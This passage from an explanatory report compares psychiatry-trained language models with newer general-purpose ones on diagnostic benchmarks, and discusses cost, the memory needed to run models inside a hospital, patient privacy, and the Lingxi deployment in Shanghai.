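### Newer models, better prompts and retrieval

A hospital could also wait for better general-purpose models. An adapted model can quickly lose its lead, as PsycoLLM did. Dai and colleagues later gave the same counsellor exam questions to DeepSeek-R1, which had no special training in psychology. R1 scored 92.2% on single-answer theory questions, against PsycoLLM's 72.6%, and 57.6% on those with several answers, against PsycoLLM's 48.6%.

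Alibaba's general-purpose models also improved quickly on MentalDx Bench without psychiatric training. Qwen2.5-72B named the right disorder for 33.6% of patients, and the later Qwen3-Max did so for 52.7%. MentalSeek-Dx still led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 10 points, but much stronger models have come out since Claude's release in September 2025 and may already have closed that gap.

The evidence that better prompts and retrieval help is weaker. In the tests described earlier, step-by-step prompts lowered diagnostic scores in *PsychBench*, retrieval helped reliably only with the artificial patients in *LingxiDiagBench*, and the gain from extra tools in the Persian interviews could be due to chance. None of these tests gave a current model the full criteria for every plausible disorder and made it rule them out one by one, as MentalSeek-Dx learned to do.

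General-purpose models aren't clearly cheaper either. Zhai and colleagues trained MentalGLM on a single graphics card, and Hu and colleagues used eight for PsycoLLM. The main expense is collecting reliable records and labels, but a hospital can reuse these whenever a better starting model appears.

The two approaches can be combined, but the benefit of psychiatric training probably shrinks as the starting model improves. The same training added 53 points to the score of the 7B version of MentalSeek-Dx and 40 points to that of the 14B version. In the study by Hisada and colleagues, training on Japanese text also helped a small model more than a larger one. Psychiatric training might therefore add only a little to the strongest current models, though even a small gain on the disorders they confuse most often could be useful.

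### Keeping records inside the hospital

Hospitals have a reason to want their own model even if it is no more accurate. Using a commercial model normally means sending the patient's record to a company's servers, and psychiatric records are among the most sensitive a hospital holds. Zhai and colleagues left GPT-4 out of their test on patients' sentences for this reason, and Lenz and colleagues filmed an actor instead of real patients. Sun and colleagues processed their training cases entirely inside the medical centre.

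Size decides what a hospital can run. At the precision Zhai and colleagues used, each parameter takes two bytes of memory:

- 7 billion parameters: 14 gigabytes
- 14 billion parameters: 28 gigabytes
- 671 billion parameters (the full DeepSeek-R1): 1,342 gigabytes

The graphics card used to train MentalGLM has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold either version of MentalSeek-Dx, while the full R1 would need 42 such cards. Small models also gain the most from psychiatric training, which makes it most attractive to hospitals with limited computing equipment.

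Privacy is a reason to run a model locally, but not necessarily to use one trained on psychiatric data. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it without sending data anywhere. Bowthorpe (2026), *AI could speed up psychosis assessment process, says study*, reports that researchers from Oxford and King's College London tested 11 language models on transcripts of psychiatric interviews. Some identified people at risk of psychosis with around 80% accuracy, and the team concluded that open-weight models could support early detection. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Phenotype Extraction from Electronic Health Records* (2025) also used 11 openly available models, to find 109 symptoms and other features in notes from a psychiatric clinic in Colombia. Even the medical centre that supplied MentalSeek-Dx's training cases was already running DeepSeek-R1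 on its own premises.

Training on patients' records also creates a privacy risk, because a language model can reproduce passages from its training text. A hospital that publishes such a model or shares it with other clinics may reveal details about its patients. A general-purpose model avoids this risk if the records it processes are not stored or used for training.

Some hospitals are deploying such models anyway. According to Yicai's *Shanghai Mental Health Center Deploys AI Tools*, the centre spent a year training a consultation model called Lingxi with the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute, a non-profit that funds brain research, and began deploying it in December 2025. Chen Jianhua, the psychiatrist leading the project, reported positive early results. Chen also co-wrote *LingxiDiagBench*, whose patients come from the same hospital, so a good score for Lingxi on that benchmark would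 not show how the model performs at other hospitals.
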